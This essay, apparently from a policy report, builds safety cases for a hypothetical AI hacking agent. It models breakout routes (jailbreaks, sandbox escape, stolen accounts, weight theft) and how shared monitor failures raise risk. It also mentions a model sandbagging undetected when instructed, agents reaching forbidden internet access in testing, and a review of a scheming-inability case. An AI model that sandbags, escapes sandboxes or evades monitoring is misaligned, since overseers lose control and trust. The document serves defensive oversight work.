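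The template gives the developer one month to correct a deployment whose risk is approaching the limit. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was short enough. This deadline works for projects that take months, but the template leaves open whether it works for faster threats, such as a hacking agent.

| Claim in the safeguards template | Applied to a hacking agent |
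|---|---|
| The only serious risk is novices on one known path | Fails, because skilled criminals could use the agent and it could also act without permission |
| The developer corrects problems within a month | Too slow |
| Safeguard tests give a cautious estimate of risk | Survives only if the testers are better than professional attackers, not just novices |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Weaker |
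| The safeguards stay in place | Weaker, because the model is now worth stealing |

The template also relies on some inability claims. Part of its evidence that the model will behave as it did in tests is that the model cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously, and that models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. An agent that has broken into a hardened network unaided undermines the first claim, and Astra's ability to sandbag undetected, when told to, weakens the second. A developer who copied the template unchanged would therefore rely on inability again, perhaps without noticing.

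### Keeping the case current

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until its retirement. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. But a reactor changes slowly, while an AI developer may replace its model several times a year. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which developers would revise as the system changes, with part of the work automated.

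The usual tool for this is a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim. For a hacking agent, this could be how long staff take to notice a jailbreak that testers have planted. If the limit is two days and staff take three in a drill, the developer knows at once that the claim has failed, without waiting for the next annual review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also calls for timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, so that a reviewer can see which model each piece of evidence came from.

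*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) gives a rule that raises confidence in a claim while an indicator stays within its limit and lowers it immediately after a violation. Zacchi illustrates the rule with a simulated system that detects construction cones. That example has no attacker looking for gaps in the detector, so a developer would need to change the rule before applying it to a safeguard that people try to break. A month without a recorded violation may mean that nobody broke the safeguard or that nobody noticed when someone did. Confidence in a hacking safeguard should rise only after somebody has tried hard to break it.

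With indicators alone, only the developer learns when a claim weakens. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that US law require a "national security case" before a developer releases a frontier system. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

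In Ortega's example, which is close to the present problem, a developer accepts that its system can help with cyberattacks but claims that its safeguards resist jailbreaks. Someone then uses a jailbreak to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer must report this even if the grid is still running, because the jailbreak weakens its claim about the safeguards. Nuclear regulators already require this kind of report. In 2024 a US power company reported that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

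If OpenAI had written a safety case claiming that its sandbox kept agents off the internet, the forbidden access that staff saw in late May would have counted as an incident, a month before the alert of 27 June. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, so a law would have to extend it to internal testing.

The proposal also rewards developers for making few claims, since fewer claims mean fewer reports. Ortega suggests letting the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It remains unclear how much an event must weaken a claim before it has to be reported. A claim that no universal jailbreak takes less than 40 expert hours is much easier to judge than a claim that the filter is "robust". The claim of robustness becomes slightly weaker every time anyone gets one bad answer through, so an agency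 could receive more reports than it can handle.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer sells an agent that has broken into a hardened test network with its safeguards off. All the numbers that follow are invented. The developer accepts that the capability is real and makes three claims:

1. On every route by which someone could regain the capability, detection and response together take less time than breakout.
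2. The chance of a breakout in any three-month period is below 10%.
3. The developer will restrict the agent and reopen the case after any of a list of events.

The developer estimates the times for each route, in days:

| Route (invented numbers) | Breakout | Detection | Response | Containment margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a trusted customer's account | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The agent escapes its sandbox | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
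| A user finds a universal jailbreak | 5 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| A customer retrains a copy through the developer's own service | 10 | 3 | 1 | +6 |
| A thief copies the weights | 21 | 7 | 1 | +13 |

The last row also covers a thief retraining the model, which could be cheap once they have the weights. An open model with the same skill needs separate treatment because the developer cannot block it. If the developer expects such a model in six months, the safety case should expire by then.

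The fastest route sets the breakout time. Here that route is a stolen account, which takes half a day, so the first claim fails. Making the filter ten times harder to break would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to break it. An easier fix is to make every trusted account wait two days before using its wider permissions from a new device. Breakout by this route then takes 2.5 days and the margin becomes +1. The sandbox, at two days, is now the fastest route.

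The developer still has to check every margin, because a slow route can be dangerous if detection is slower. If staff took 30 days to notice stolen weights, the margin for that route would be −10 days, even though copying the weights takes longer than any other breakout in the table.

### From breakout times to a probability

Because breakout times vary, an attacker can succeed before the developer responds even when the average margin is positive. Suppose a search for a jailbreak is equally likely to succeed at any moment and takes five days on average, while the developer always shuts it down after three. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is 1 − exp(−3/5), or 45%, despite an average margin of two days. This chance depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving the developer's response time would reduce it as much as doubling the attacker's average search time.

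The developer also has to estimate how many serious attempts to expect each year. Multiplying that number by the share that succeed gives a hazard rate, here the average number of breakouts per year.

| Route (invented numbers) | Serious attempts per year | Share that succeed before the response | Breakouts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 2 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Sandbox escape | 0.5 | 39% | 0.20 |
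| Retraining service | 0.3 | 33% | 0.10 |
| Stolen account, with the waiting period | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Copied weights | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Total | 4.3 | | 1.30 |

The shares for stolen accounts and copied weights are low because the waiting period and a limit on outgoing traffic set a minimum time that even a lucky attacker cannot shorten. These attacks succeed only when detection is unusually slow.

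If a route produces breakouts at a steady rate λ, the chance that it produces none within a window w is exp(−λ × w). If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them produces a breakout is the product of these terms, so the rates add up:

chance of a breakout within w = 1 − exp(−w × sum of the rates)

For three months, w is 0.25 years and the chance is 1 − exp(−0.25 × 1.30), or 28%. Over a full year it is 73%. The case is well over its 10% limit, although every containment margin is now positive.

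The sandbox has the shortest breakout time, but jailbreaks account for about 70% of the expected breakouts. The developer therefore has to use the shortest breakout time to decide how fast its staff must be able to react, and the hazard rates to decide which repairs would prevent the most breakouts. To pass, the developer could withdraw the retraining service and sell only to vetted customers, which might cut serious jailbreak attempts from two a year to 0.2. Together, these changes would reduce the total to 0.39 expected breakouts a year and the chance of a breakout within three months to about 9%. Thieves might then try harder to steal the vetted customers' accounts, so the developer would need a new estimate of the rate of account theft.

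A shorter window can make the same risk look smaller. At the original rates, the chance of a breakout within four weeks is 9.5%. A developer who renewed the case every four weeks could claim to meet a 10% limit each time and still have a 73% chance of a breakout over the year. A regulator should therefore set the limit for a fixed period, however often the developer reviews the case.

### When several routes fail together

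The formula assumes that the routes fail independently, but several usually depend on the same equipment and people. Suppose one monitoring service produces all the alerts, and a faulty update silently stops them. Nobody interrupts any attempt, so all 4.3 attempts a year become breakouts, instead of 1.3. The chance of a breakout within three months rises from 28% to 66%. Testers who examined each route separately, with the monitor working, would not have found this shared weakness.

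A shared cause can make two routes more likely to open together without making a breakout more likely. Suppose one program runs the classifier and controls the sandbox's network traffic, and a flaw in it opens both routes once every ten years on average. If the rates for jailbreaks and sandbox escapes already include these events, adding the rates counts them twice. The chance of at least one breakout in three months is then 26% rather than the formula's 28%. But the chance that both routes open in the same three months rises from 1.0% to 2.9%, and the developer's staff would have to deal with both at once. The developer should list a shared flaw as a separate route and count it only once.

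Independence matters even more when the developer multiplies the failure rates of several barriers, as in the earlier sandbox example. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different programmers wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. According to the paper, the problem is worse when one AI system writes, defends and tests the software, because a flaw it tends to overlook can get through all three stages. A developer whose own model helped write and attack the classifier should assume shared blind spots until people or unrelated models have also tested the classifier.

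### What should reopen the case

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and notes that more detail is needed on what would make an update necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that every certificate state the model version, safeguard settings and form of release it covers, with clear criteria for which changes require a new evaluation. For a hacking agent, the list could look like this:

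| Change | What it could weaken | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Every estimate in the case | Repeat the capability and safeguard tests before release |
| New tool, such as internet access | The limits on what the agent can reach | Test the sandbox again with the tool switched on |
| New permission, or more trusted customers | The estimate for stolen accounts | Recalculate before making the change |
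| New jailbreak | The time needed to get past the filter | If it is universal, restrict the agent first and then retest |
| Missed alert or slow drill | Detection and response times | Recalculate every margin that relies on the same monitor or staff |
| Open model with the same skill | The benefit of the restrictions, and assumptions about attackers' tools | Review both |

The developer should finish the review before introducing a new model, tool or permission, since it can plan for these changes. Jailbreaks and missed alerts come without warning, so the developer should tighten restrictions while the review is under way. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, requires that no system in use ever have an invalid safety argument. A developer can meet that standard only if restrictions tighten automatically when a case expires or one of its claims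 fails.

Once an open model catches up with a restricted agent, attackers no longer need the agent, so the restrictions protect fewer people and still slow down defenders. That is a reason to loosen them. But attackers can also use the open model to search for jailbreaks or steal credentials, which shortens several breakout times in the safety case. A developer might reasonably allow customers more defensive uses while tightening security around the agent's weights.

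### Objections to putting numbers on it

Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk, because a number would make the assessment look more rigorous than current methods allow. Calculations by Barrett and colleagues support this caution. Barrett's group split the claim that a developer can detect a new attack and shut the system down within seven days into seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With lower example values, including 60% for detecting the attack within a day, overall confidence fell to about 20%. The group also tried replacing human experts with a panel of language models to make the estimates easier to reproduce, though this does not ensure that the estimates are accurate.

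OpenAI seems to accept part of this objection. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

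A developer can measure some of the inputs. Red teams can measure how long a jailbreak takes, and unannounced drills can measure detection and response. The number of serious attempts is the weakest input, because nobody knows how many skilled attackers will try. But a developer who releases the agent without estimating that number is assuming it is low enough, and writing down an estimate lets others challenge it.

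Developers also assess their own safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found that the argument did not define severe harm or make clear which Google employees would use the model. DeepMind had also argued that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm under normal oversight, but the reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They concluded that DeepMind's tests gave only weak support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

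DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the argument, since outsiders could not have found these problems otherwise. The review also shows that outside scrutiny need not take much labour, as six people completed it in three months, working about one day a week with little help from DeepMind. Three months is still a long time when a developer releases new models every few months. Reviewers could examine the whole argument once and then recheck only the claims that a change affects, but a new model may affect nearly all of them. The reviewers noted that DeepMind was trying to build many of the abilities that would invalidate its safety case, and they wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

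The remaining objection is false precision, because the 28% figure looks like a measurement but comes from guesses. The developer can reply by showing how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the decision. If every rate in the worked case were halved, the three-month chance of a breakout would be 15%, and if every rate were doubled, it would be 48%. The original design exceeds the 10% limit either way. The stricter design, with vetted customers and no retraining service, comes out at 9%, but the same errors would put it anywhere from 5% to 18%. The estimates are therefore good enough to reject the original design but not to approve the stricter one. Before approving it, a regulator should ask for better evidence on sandbox escapes, which account for half of its remaining risk.
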